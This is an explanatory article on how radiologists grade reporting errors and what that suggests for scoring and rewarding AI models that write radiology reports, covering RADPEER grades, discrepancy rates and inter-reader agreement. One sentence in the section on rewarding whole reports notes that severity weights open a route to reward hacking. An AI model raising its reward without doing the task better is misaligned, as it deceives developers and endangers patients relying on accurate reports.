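# Radiology error grading as a guide to rewarding medical vision-language models

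## Radiology reports and the models trained to write them

A radiology report is a doctor's written interpretation of medical images such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can now draft these reports. Researchers train and test these models largely by comparing their drafts with radiologists' reports, which requires a rule for how much each mistake counts. Radiologists have long faced a similar question when they review one another's work. In the United States, for example, they grade a colleague's earlier interpretation on a scale called RADPEER. Radiologists' scales, and their disagreements over how to apply them, offer some guidance on scoring models.

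A chest X-ray of a 75-year-old might show both a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung builds up pressure on the lung and the heart, and calcium in the wall of the aorta. The radiologist's report lists both. If one model's report leaves out the pneumothorax and another's leaves out the calcium, a plain error count gives each report one error. Yet missing the pneumothorax could kill the patient, while missing the calcium would not change the patient's care, because calcification of the aorta is ordinary at 75. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same contrast to argue for scores that weigh errors by severity. Severity also depends on the patient. The paper adds that the same calcification in a 25-year-old may need action, because it has appeared unusually early.

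In this example, the radiologist's report is the reference report and the models' reports are candidate reports. Both mistakes are omissions, meaning the report leaves out a finding that is present. A hallucinated finding is the opposite mistake, where the report states a finding without support. An error is clinically significant if it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up, and here only the missed pneumothorax would.

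### Findings, impression and disagreement

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a standard format for reports. The findings section describes what the images show, in anatomical and pathological terms. The impression gives the conclusion, with a specific diagnosis where possible, alternative diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis. For the patient above, the findings might describe a collapsed left lung and a heart pushed to the right, and the impression would name a left tension pneumothorax. The document also lists pneumothorax among the findings that may justify contacting the treating doctor at once, outside the usual reporting channels.

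Some models write only the findings. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, train one to do this for a single frontal chest X-ray. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, train a model to write both the findings and the impression, and they note that the impression can then contain a diagnosis that the findings don't support.

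A discrepancy is any difference between two interpretations of the same images, whether or not anyone made an error. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) put the published discrepancy rate at 3% to 30% of reports. The college counts a discrepancy as an error only if most radiologists could reasonably have been expected to see the finding that the first reader missed. If the finding stands out only with hindsight, usually because later scans or laboratory results have come in, the first reader did not make an error. The college's 2026 consultation draft, *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)*, keeps a similar test for errors but reserves the word "discrepancy" for cases where reasonable practitioners might differ. The broader definition, any difference between two readings, is more useful for comparing models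 with radiologists because it doesn't assume who was right.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a study of hindsight in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. Readers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms, compared with 75% for readers who did. Brady also cites an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans and had major discrepancies with colleagues' earlier reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. He concludes that a report is an opinion reached by weighing evidence, and that "error" is often the wrong word for a difference between two reports. He still puts the everyday rate of actual errors at 3% to 5% of studies.

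Comparing a model's report with a reference report can detect discrepancies but cannot show which report is wrong. If a model correctly lists a small lung nodule that the radiologist overlooked, the comparison counts the nodule as a hallucinated finding.

### From image to text

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors. An adapter converts those vectors into input that a language model can use. The language model then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) describe a chest X-ray model of this type in *CARE-X*. Its language model has 3.8 billion parameters, and its adapter is a small two-layer network. The team first trained the encoder on pairs of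 X-rays and reports, then the adapter with the other two parts frozen, and finally the adapter together with a small set of weights added to the language model.

The reports for this kind of training come from hospital archives. The main public dataset is MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) assembled from the records of one Boston hospital. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, and each study comes with the report that a practising radiologist dictated during routine care. Those radiologists could see a short summary of the patient's condition and compare the new images with old ones. A model that receives a single image has less information. Gundersen and colleagues therefore test their model on reports with references to earlier studies removed, since no model could infer from one X-ray that an effusion (fluid around the lung) has grown since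 last week.

Training on these reports usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. At each position in the reference report, the model predicts the next token from the image and from the reference report's own earlier tokens. The procedure adjusts the model to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y^*_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the reference report, and $T$ is the report's length. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each reference token, not on how it divided the rest among other tokens.

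Suppose the reference report contains the sentence "There is a small effusion and no pneumothorax." After "There is a", the model gives "small" a probability of 10% and "tiny" 90%. After "and", it gives "no" 10% and "a" 90%. If each word is one token, each of these positions adds $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30, to the loss, even though "tiny" instead of "small" is a matter of taste and "a" instead of "no" reports a collapsed lung that the patient does not have. Ranjit and colleagues criticise the method in general for penalising a reversed yes-or-no answer no more than a harmless change of wording, and the omission of a life-threatening finding no more than that of a trivial one. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, a long sentence about wear in the spine can also contribute more to it than the two words "tension pneumothorax".

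Supervised fine-tuning is still necessary. It teaches a model the vocabulary and layout of reports, and Gundersen and colleagues found that their best results depended on a strong round of it before any other training. However, it does not provide a way to judge a finished report as a whole.

### Rewarding whole reports

Reinforcement learning supplies that judgement. The model writes complete reports, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward reports more likely. Most of the radiology work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO. Its predecessor, PPO, needed a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several reports for the same image and compares each report's reward with those of the group. Du and colleagues sample four reports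 per case, and Gundersen and colleagues sample eight.

For a group of $G$ reports with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of report $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that report more probable and a negative one makes them less probable. Take four reports with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4, so the differences from the mean are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The squares of these average 0.02, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.141. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training pushes the model away from the first report and towards the last, and the two in the middle add nothing to the push. (This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing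 the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give ±1.22.)

Two further terms keep the updates small. One limits how much a single step can change a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for moving away from a fixed earlier version.

The formula gives every token in a report the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so if a report catches a pneumothorax but misstates a catheter's position, the correct finding and the error are rewarded or penalized together. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same advantages as the four above, although the reports barely differ. The size of a penalty therefore matters only relative to the other reports in the group.

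If the group contains four reports on the 75-year-old, two that omit the pneumothorax and two that omit the calcification, a plain error count gives all four the same reward. Their advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing about which omission is worse. A severity weight, which scales the penalty for each error by its clinical consequence, would give the two omissions different rewards. It would also create a new opportunity for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task any better.

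### Scores, rankings and agreement

The reward has to come from an automatic score because people cannot grade reports as fast as training generates them. Gundersen and colleagues sample eight reports for each of 512 prompts at each of 300 training steps, or about 1.2 million candidate reports in one run. Five older scores recur in this work. Two of them use F1, which combines the share of the candidate report's content that is in the reference report with the share of the reference's content that is in the candidate.

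- BLEU measures how many short runs of words the two reports have in common.
- BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning, using a language model's numerical representation of each word.
- CheXbert F1 uses a program that labels each report for 14 chest observations, and measures how well the labels match.
- RadGraph F1 extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports, and measures the overlap.
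- RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a CheXbert similarity into one number meant to track radiologists' judgement, with lower values better.

These scores improve on one another in some respects. "No pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" share few words, so their BLEU score would be low, but BERTScore should rate them as close, according to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review. The same review warns that BERTScore can also reward a plausible but false statement. Baharoon and colleagues observe that none of the five scores explicitly accounts for differences in severity between findings.

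Researchers test a score by comparing how it ranks reports with how radiologists rank them, often using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of report pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and with no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

Such a test is only as good as the radiologists' own consistency. The usual measure of inter-reader agreement, how far independent readers give the same case the same grade, is kappa:

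$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level and negative when it is worse than chance.

Suppose two readers grade the same 100 errors, each calls 10 of them clinically significant, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would say "significant" for 1% of the errors (0.1 × 0.1) and "not significant" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is much lower than the raw agreement because 85 of the 90 agreements are on errors that both readers called not significant. Of the 10 errors that the first reader called significant, the second agreed on only 5.

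Kappa depends heavily on how common each grade is. If each reader had called half the cases significant, still with 90% agreement, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Serious errors are a small minority in most collections of radiology reports, so readers can agree on a high percentage of cases and still have a modest kappa. For scales with more than two grades, there is also a weighted kappa. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of fetal heart-rate readings, explains that weighted kappa puts more emphasis on large differences between ratings than on small ones.

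## How radiologists grade each other's errors

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs RADPEER, a program that began in 2002 and lets radiologists review one another's work during their routine reading. A radiologist who reads a new scan usually compares it with the patient's earlier scans of the same area, and in doing so forms an opinion of the earlier report. According to ACR's *RADPEER* page, the comparison becomes a peer review once the radiologist scores that report, with no extra reading of the images.

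Suppose a patient has a chest CT in March and another in September. The radiologist who reads the September scan looks at the March images and report and enters a score, along with the type of scan and the identity of the March radiologist. Most scores then go to the ACR with the department's next batch. The software holds back the more serious scores until the department's chair or quality committee has reviewed the case, and the committee can change the score, according to ACR's *RADPEER User Instructions*. The ACR compiles statistics for each radiologist and each facility. *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017) reports that more than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups had taken part by 2017.

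### The grades

The 2002 scale had four points. A 1 meant that the reviewer agreed with the earlier report. The other three scores marked errors in diagnosis, with higher scores for diagnoses that should have been easier. A 2 meant that radiologists would not usually make the correct diagnosis, a 3 that they usually should, and a 4 that they almost always should.

Score 3 was ambiguous because it differed from a 4 only by the gap between "usually" and "almost always", which each reviewer had to judge alone. The definition also left out harm to the patient, yet researchers commonly counted 3s and 4s together as "clinically significant" discrepancies. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) reports a pilot at outpatient clinics in Alberta, Canada, that followed this convention. The reviewers found 12 discrepancies and scored 10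 of them 3 or 4. The 12 included a calcified plaque on the lining of a lung, an old compression fracture in the spine, a stable calcified lesion in a shoulder blade, and a normal part of a kidney reported as a cyst. Because only two of the 12 scored lower, at least two of those four findings must have counted as clinically significant, though findings of this kind often need no treatment.

The ACR later let reviewers mark clinical significance separately, and in 2016 it dropped the score of 4, leaving five grades. The definitions below come from the ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, and the examples come from the user instructions.

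| Grade | Definition | Clinical significance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Concur with interpretation" | – | – |
| 2a | "Discrepancy in interpretation / not ordinarily expected to be made (understandable miss)" | Unlikely | 5 mm pneumothorax on an overexposed portable chest X-ray |
| 2b | As 2a | Likely | Subtle or early lung cancer on chest CT |
| 3a | "Discrepancy in interpretation / should be made most of the time" | Unlikely | 3 cm thyroid mass on chest CT |
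| 3b | As 3a | Likely | Fluid around the heart on chest CT |

The wording is clumsy. What radiologists are or aren't expected to make is the correct diagnosis, not the discrepancy.

The grades also apply to overcalls, which are findings that the images do not support. In one 3b example, a radiologist mistook a fold of a newborn's skin for a pneumothorax, and doctors then put a tube into the baby's chest. In several other examples, the grade depends on the patient's circumstances. Missing free air in the abdomen is a 3a if the patient had abdominal surgery the day before, because some air is normal then. Missing a 1.5 cm adrenal mass is a 3b if the patient also has a lung mass, presumably because the cancer may have spread. Some of the examples are debatable, such as a missed 3 cm thyroid mass. Many radiologists would recommend an ultrasound for it, so missing it could change the patient's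 follow-up.

### Difficulty and consequence

The number and the letter in a RADPEER grade measure different things. A small subdural hematoma, which is bleeding under the brain's outer lining, is a 3b in the ACR's examples when a radiologist misses it on a brain CT. It is a 2b when it lies around the tentorium, a fold of that lining above the cerebellum, where it is harder to see. The letter is the same because the bleed is likely to matter either way. The number is lower because the first reader is less to blame. (The Royal College of Radiologists' test for an error, whether most radiologists could have been expected to see the finding, is also a test of difficulty alone.)

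In practice, the clinical significance of an error often doesn't match how understandable the error was. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) graded 175 discrepancies in CT reports by trainees at a hospital in Pondicherry, India. Of the 75 likely to be clinically significant, 34 were understandable misses. Of the 65 that the trainee should have got right, 24 were unlikely to be clinically significant.

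A reward for a model should depend on the letter, because a patient whose early lung cancer goes unreported is no better off if the miss was understandable.

Treating the five grades as a single scale, with a penalty of 0 for grade 1, 1 for 2a, 2 for 2b, 3 for 3a and 4 for 3b, can reward the wrong reports. Suppose a chest CT shows both a subtle early lung cancer and a 3 cm thyroid mass. A model writes four reports, two that omit only the cancer (2b) and two that omit only the thyroid mass (3a). The rewards are −2, −2, −3 and −3, with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO then gives the reports that omit the cancer an advantage of +1 and the others −1, which trains the model to mention the thyroid mass and leave out the cancer. With a penalty of 1 for any b grade and none for an a grade, the signs of the advantages reverse.

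GRPO already provides much of the leniency that might seem due when a model misses what experts miss. If every report in the group misses a subtle cancer, the penalty cancels out. If one report in eight catches it, that report gains a large advantage, as a rare success should. How hard a finding is for radiologists may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

Difficulty might even be a reason to penalize a model's error more heavily. If a radiologist checks the model's drafts before they reach the patient's doctor, the radiologist will probably correct most of the 3b errors but is more likely to miss the 2b errors.

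Some reference reports include findings that cannot be determined from the model's input, such as a change since an earlier X-ray. Penalising a model for omitting these findings would encourage guessing, so they should be removed from the reference report before scoring, as they were in Gundersen and colleagues' tests.

### How often reviewers find errors

Published rates of clinically significant discrepancies differ by a factor of more than ten. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Siminoski and Davis, 2016) reports the lowest rate cited here, with a score of 3 or 4 in 0.42% of 29,044 reviews. The rate in the pilot was 0.6% of 1,705 reviews. In both, software picked earlier studies at random and offered them for scoring to radiologists who were already reading a related case.

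The CT studies used a different design. In Pondicherry, trainees wrote provisional reports on 1,250 scans while on call, consultants issued the final reports within 24 hours, and other senior radiologists compared the two versions. Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues did much the same in *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (2021), with 7,209 after-hours scans at a German university hospital and a severity scale other than RADPEER. Both studies found clinically significant differences in 6% of reports.

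A third design uses earlier scans of patients who were later diagnosed with a disease. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* (Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues, 2022) reviewed scans taken between one month and three years before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer.

| Study | Reports | Comparison | Any discrepancy | Clinically significant |
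|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keeffe and colleagues (2016) | 29,044 from an outpatient practice | Colleague scores an earlier report | 0.69% | 0.42% (scores 3 and 4) |
| O'Keeffe and colleagues (2013) | 1,705 from outpatient clinics, no CT or MRI | Colleague scores an earlier report | 0.7% | 0.6% (scores 3 and 4) |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 1,250 on-call CT | Trainee's draft against consultant's final report | 14% | 6% (2b and 3b) |
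| Storjohann and colleagues | 7,209 after-hours CT | Draft against the version corrected next day | 17% | 6% |
| Hoogenboom and colleagues | 48 CT before a cancer diagnosis | Radiologist who knows the diagnosis scores the report | 56% | Not given |

Different definitions could explain only a small part of the gap. The outpatient studies counted scores of 3 and 4, which measure difficulty, while the Pondicherry study counted the b grades. Counting the Pondicherry cases by number instead, with 3a and 3b together, gives 65 of 1,250, or 5.2%.

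The mix of patients and the experience of the people writing the reports matter more. Outpatient work includes many normal studies, and reviewers in the pilot disagreed with none of the reports on its 385 mammograms. On-call CT patients are often acutely ill, so their scans contain more findings that can be missed. Qualified radiologists with an average of about 16 years' experience wrote the outpatient reports. In Pondicherry, the discrepancy rate fell from 18% for first-year trainees to 7% for third-years. (These two rates are approximate because the yearly counts add up to 152 discrepancies, not 175.) But inexperience is probably not the whole explanation, because board-certified radiologists wrote 31% of the reports in the German study.

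The reviewer's task differs too. A consultant who signs a final report is responsible for it and so has good reason to correct its faults. A RADPEER reviewer is busy with another patient's scan, and a high score creates work for a committee and may cause trouble for a colleague. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that their own reviewers gave a score of 1 to cases that should have received a 2. Only 0.1% of their cases scored a 2, compared with 1.4% to 3.6% in other RADPEER studies. They also cite an institution where the rate of 2s varied from 0% to 7.3% among radiologists. Brady's estimate that 3% to 5% of everyday studies contain an error also suggests that the outpatient figures are too low, although his estimate includes errors that were not significant.

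The pancreatic cancer study's high rate is partly due to its design. It left out patients whose earlier report had clearly noted a mass, and the radiologist who assigned the grades knew where the tumour had later appeared. But hindsight does not fully explain the result, because two radiologists who did not know which patients had developed cancer each suspected a mass in about half of the 60 earlier CT scans, and in only about 1% of the scans from people who stayed free of the disease.

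None of these rates can serve as a general human benchmark for a model. A model with clinically significant errors in 6% of its CT reports would look 14 times worse than the outpatient radiologists and about as good as the on-call doctors. For a fair comparison, the same graders need to review the model's reports and the doctors' reports on the same cases.

### Causes and urgency

Two other schemes add information that RADPEER grades lack. The first classifies errors by cause. For discrepancies graded 2b or higher, the ACR lets the reviewer record one of three reasons: perception, interpretation or communication. Failing to see a lung nodule is a perception error. Seeing it but mistaking it for a scar is an interpretation error. Recognising it as suspicious but not making clear in the report that the patient needs another scan is a communication error.

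Perceptual errors seem to be the most common. Missed diagnoses accounted for 75% of the disagreements in the 2016 outpatient study. Hoogenboom and colleagues used a finer classification and recorded 50 errors across CT and MRI. In 26, the radiologist underread the scan, which mostly means not seeing the abnormality. Another 10 were cases of "satisfaction of search", in which a reader finds one abnormality and stops looking for others. Faulty reasoning explained 6 and poor communication 4.

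For a model, the cause of an error suggests what to repair. If the vision encoder fails to capture a nodule, rewarding better wording will not fix the error. But the report alone rarely reveals the cause. When a report omits a nodule, the encoder may have failed to capture it, or the language model may have failed to write it down. Researchers would need further tests to tell which, such as asking the model directly whether the image shows a nodule. Knowing the cause also does not show how severe the error is. A patient with an untreated tension pneumothorax is in the same danger whether the reader overlooked it or saw it and described it badly.

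The other scheme sorts findings by how soon someone must act. *Analysis of critical report notification from musculoskeletal radiology* summarises the ACR's guidance on situations that call for more than a routine report. These include findings that need immediate or urgent intervention, and significant, unexpected findings that can wait but may get worse if nobody acts. (The guidance also lists conflicts with an earlier report on the same examination, but these concern the reports rather than the finding.) Findings that need only a routine report make up a third tier. On a chest X-ray, a tension pneumothorax belongs in the urgent tier, a suspicious lung nodule in the middle one, and aortic calcification in a 75-year-old in the routine one.

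These tiers would help in setting severity weights because RADPEER's letter is coarse. Missing the tension pneumothorax and missing the nodule are both likely to be clinically significant, so a reward based on the letter alone would penalise them equally. But urgency is an imperfect measure of harm. An early lung cancer can wait a week but can still kill the patient if it is never reported, so a weight based only on urgency would penalise its omission too lightly. The tiers also apply only to real findings, and a hallucinated pneumothorax can lead to urgent treatment that the patient does not need, as it did for the newborn with the skin fold.

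### Scored review and peer learning

Many radiologists want to replace scores with peer learning, in which a department collects instructive errors and good catches and discusses them without grading anyone. *Peerless Review*, an article by Orenstein in the trade magazine *Radiology Today*, describes this change at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts. Under RADPEER, a computer picked two cases a day for each radiologist to score. Radiologists could skip a case, and many did when it was hard or contained a mistake. About 99% of the scores were 1s, a figure that Jennifer Broder, who oversaw quality there, did not believe. Staff worried about who would see a bad score, even though the department did nothing with the scores. Reviewers also knew who had written the earlier report and had a newer scan to compare it with, so loyalty and hindsight could affect their scores.

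The department recorded 64 discrepancies in ten months of RADPEER, compared with 488 discrepancies and 396 "great calls" in ten months of peer learning, which showed cases anonymously. The increase suggests that radiologists had been noticing, or could have noticed, far more errors than they scored under RADPEER. It doesn't give an error rate, because radiologists choose which cases to submit under peer learning.

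*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* draws on several such experiences and similarly concludes that scored review leads to under-reporting. It also concludes that scored review very rarely identifies radiologists who perform poorly, although finding them is one of the main reasons for keeping individual scores. Reviewers also often disagree about the grade, as *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* found.

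Defenders of scored review reply partly that departments have run it badly. O'Keeffe and colleagues built it into the radiologists' ordinary software and had the computer choose the cases. Reviewers completed 93% of their assignments, up from 76% in the pilot. In an anonymous survey, 94% of the radiologists called peer review worthwhile and 90% thought their own scores appropriate. The 2017 white paper on RADPEER also describes nonpunitive learning as the program's central goal. Scores also give administrators and outside bodies the numbers they often ask for. David Larson, who developed an early peer learning program, concedes in Orenstein's article that his approach does not provide them. Peer learning can still satisfy accreditors, and *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes one department's program that meets their requirements for physician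 peer review.

The critics have the better case on counting errors. The 2016 study chose cases at random and got nearly all of them reviewed, which should have prevented skipped cases, but it still found discrepancies in only 0.69% of reports, well below the 2.9% to 4.4% in older RADPEER studies. Easy cases may partly explain the low rate, but it is not evidence that radiologists had become more candid. Scored review does have one advantage for anyone designing a reward, since it grades each case, while peer learning produces a good collection of hard cases without grades.

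Some of the objections also matter less for models. A radiologist who grades an anonymous report from a model has no colleague to protect, and no radiologist's career depends on the grade. Hindsight, the choice of cases and disagreement over grades remain problems.

The ACR has been moving towards combining the two approaches. In 2026 it still offered RADPEER by annual subscription but was advertising a replacement, RADPEER QI, which keeps routine scored review and adds tools for collecting cases and running learning conferences. The ACR announced a summer 2026 launch on its login page and described the new program as "coming soon" on the main RADPEER page.

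### Different scales under the name RADPEER

Researchers also use RADPEER to grade reports written by AI, but not always with the ACR's scale. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation*, had two radiologists grade summaries of the changes between two chest X-rays. Their "RADPEER" scale runs from 1, a clinically important discrepancy, to 5, complete agreement, whereas 1 is the best score on the ACR's scale.

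The middle of that scale is also out of order. A 2 is a discrepancy unlikely to affect the patient's management, while a 3 is a minor discrepancy "with clinical impact". The paper presents the new model's median score of 3 as an improvement over an older model's 2, but by these definitions the new model's typical discrepancy would affect care, while the older model's probably would not.

*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reversed five-point scale to test Janus-Pro-CXR, a chest X-ray model. Its scale keeps the ACR's categories but renumbers them.

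| ACR grade | Meaning | Score in Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Clinically significant discrepancy | 1 |
| 3a | Clinically insignificant discrepancy | 2 |
| 2b | Understandable miss, clinically significant | 3 |
| 2a | Understandable miss, clinically insignificant | 4 |
| 1 | Complete agreement | 5 |

The paper reports average scores on this scale, including 3.10 for the model's unaided reports on 300 X-rays. Averaging has the same problem as the ladder of penalties, because an understandable miss that harms the patient scores higher than an obvious one that doesn't. An average of 3 can also mean that no report contains a clinically significant error (half score 2 and half score 4), that half of them do (half score 1 and half score 5), or that all of them do (every report scores 3). The share of reports in the ACR's grades 2b and 3b would distinguish the three cases.

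## How far radiologists agree about severity

A count of reports with clinically significant errors is useful only if different radiologists would fault roughly the same reports. Tests of RADPEER have found little agreement. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 subspecialists scored 25 cases that a department had recorded as discrepancies. They saw the anonymised images, the reason for the scan and a description of the discrepancy, but not the original report. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16), and grouping scores 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 raised it only to 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27). In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. In 2013, Mucci and colleagues reported kappas of 0.12 to 0.20 from six discrepancy meetings, where 11 to 16 radiologists scored the same cases.

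RADPEER scores grade difficulty, so low agreement on them does not prove that radiologists disagree about consequences. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had reviewers judge consequences directly. They tested MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, on 561 studies. Each study had one report by the model and one by a radiologist. Three reviewers from a pool of nine checked both reports against the images without knowing which was the model's. The reviewers scored a report 1 if it had a clinically significant error, 2 if it had only insignificant errors and 3 if it was acceptable.

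Agreement on these scores, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this moderate, which seems generous because three unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.33 on average. If the calculation allowed for ties, 0.44 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.16 between pairs of reviewers. For more than 80% of the errors, only one of the three reviewers flagged a problem. In one report, one reviewer found a significant omission, another found an insignificant error in one sentence, and the third saw no need for changes.

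Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *From Revisions to Insights*, found better agreement, depending on the measure. Three neuroradiologists compared draft and final versions of 50 reports written by GPT-4 and classified each difference as major, minor, addition, stylistic or other. They received no definitions and used the terms as they did at work. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.35 for severity. With quadratic weights, which give partial credit for near misses, kappa was 0.62.

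### Agreement on errors and on their significance

Radiologists can disagree about whether an error exists or about whether it matters. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) collected data that help separate the two. Their dataset, MetricEval-BodyCT, starts from 100 reports by radiologists, half on chest CT and half on CT of the abdomen and pelvis. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each report three times and planted up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists from a group of four then compared each of the 300 candidate reports with its reference report, without knowing which errors the model had planted. For every error they found, they recorded its type, its line and whether it would change the patient's management or follow-up.

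The radiologists logged 1,582 errors over 600 readings. Of these, 57% were hallucinated findings, defined here as findings the reference report didn't support, 14% were errors of certainty, such as "possible" for "definite", and 9% were omissions. The two readers' error counts agreed with a tau of 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.49) for clinically significant errors alone. Ignoring ties, this means two radiologists put about 85% of report pairs in the same order by total errors, but only 70% by significant errors.

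Part of the drop comes from the small number of significant errors. The radiologists rated only 29% of the errors significant, or fewer than one per reading. When most counts are that low, one changed judgement can move a report past many others in the ranking.

The cut-off for significance also seems uncertain. The language model planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists judged most of the errors they logged insignificant, including 71% of the hallucinated findings. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors they logged only three errors, none of them significant. A language model may therefore class far more errors as serious than a radiologist would.

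The radiologists also ranked each patient's three candidate reports by how faithful they were to the reference report. Tau for these rankings was 0.65, close to its value for total errors. Radiologists can often agree on which of two reports is better without agreeing on which errors are significant. This is encouraging for GRPO, which only needs comparisons between reports on the same images.

### Why other studies find more agreement

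Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for ReXVal, a chest X-ray dataset, and *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the agreement between them as a tau of 0.81. This figure covers all errors, so the fair comparison is with 0.69 rather than 0.40. For counts split into finer categories, the same paper gives values of 0.41 to 0.60.

Two radiologists can have a high tau even if one is stricter than the other. If one always counts one more error than the other, they still rank the reports identically. In ReXVal, the average difference between two radiologists' counts of significant errors ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 per report, depending on the pair.

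ReXVal's task was probably easier too. Its candidates were reports retrieved from a training set, four for each reference report, so some were presumably very inaccurate and others nearly correct. MetricEval-BodyCT's candidates were edited copies of the reference report, and CT reports are longer. When a study pools different patients, report length can create agreement, because a report with many findings has more chances for error. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), which tests an inexpensive automatic judge, finds that agreement on such datasets partly reflects report size and the definition of an error.

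Agreement on significance can nevertheless be high. In RadPref, another chest X-ray dataset, three cardiothoracic radiologists annotated 200 candidate reports. Corbière and colleagues report an average tau between the radiologists of 0.89 for all errors and 0.77 for significant ones. Each pair of candidates had one report from the medical model MedGemma and one from a GPT model, which may have made the differences obvious. The radiologists also graded false and missing findings with labels such as "urgent" and "actionable", which may be easier to apply consistently than a yes-or-no judgement of significance. Either could explain the high agreement, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

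Studies of second opinions also report good agreement. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016), two radiology fellows compared 2,326 pairs of CT and MRI reports on a five-point scale whose top two grades meant the patient's management would likely change. Their weighted kappa was 0.93. *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* used a similar design on 70 cases and found a kappa of 0.67.

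| Study | Task | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* | Score known discrepancies on RADPEER | 21 | Kappa 0.11, or 0.20 with two grades |
| Sharma and colleagues | Check chest X-ray reports against the images | 3 per report | W 0.44 |
| Lyo and colleagues | Classify differences between two reports | 3 | Kappa 0.35, weighted 0.62 |
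| Corbière and colleagues, MetricEval-BodyCT | Count errors in CT reports against a reference report | 2 per report | Tau 0.69 for all errors, 0.40 for significant ones |
| Ostmeier and colleagues, ReXVal | Count errors in chest X-ray reports against a reference report | 6 | Tau 0.81 for all errors |
| Corbière and colleagues, RadPref | Annotate errors in chest X-ray reports | 3 | Tau 0.89 for all errors, 0.77 for significant ones |
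| *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* | Grade differences between two reports | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.93 |
| *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* | Grade differences between two CT reports | 2 | Kappa 0.67 |

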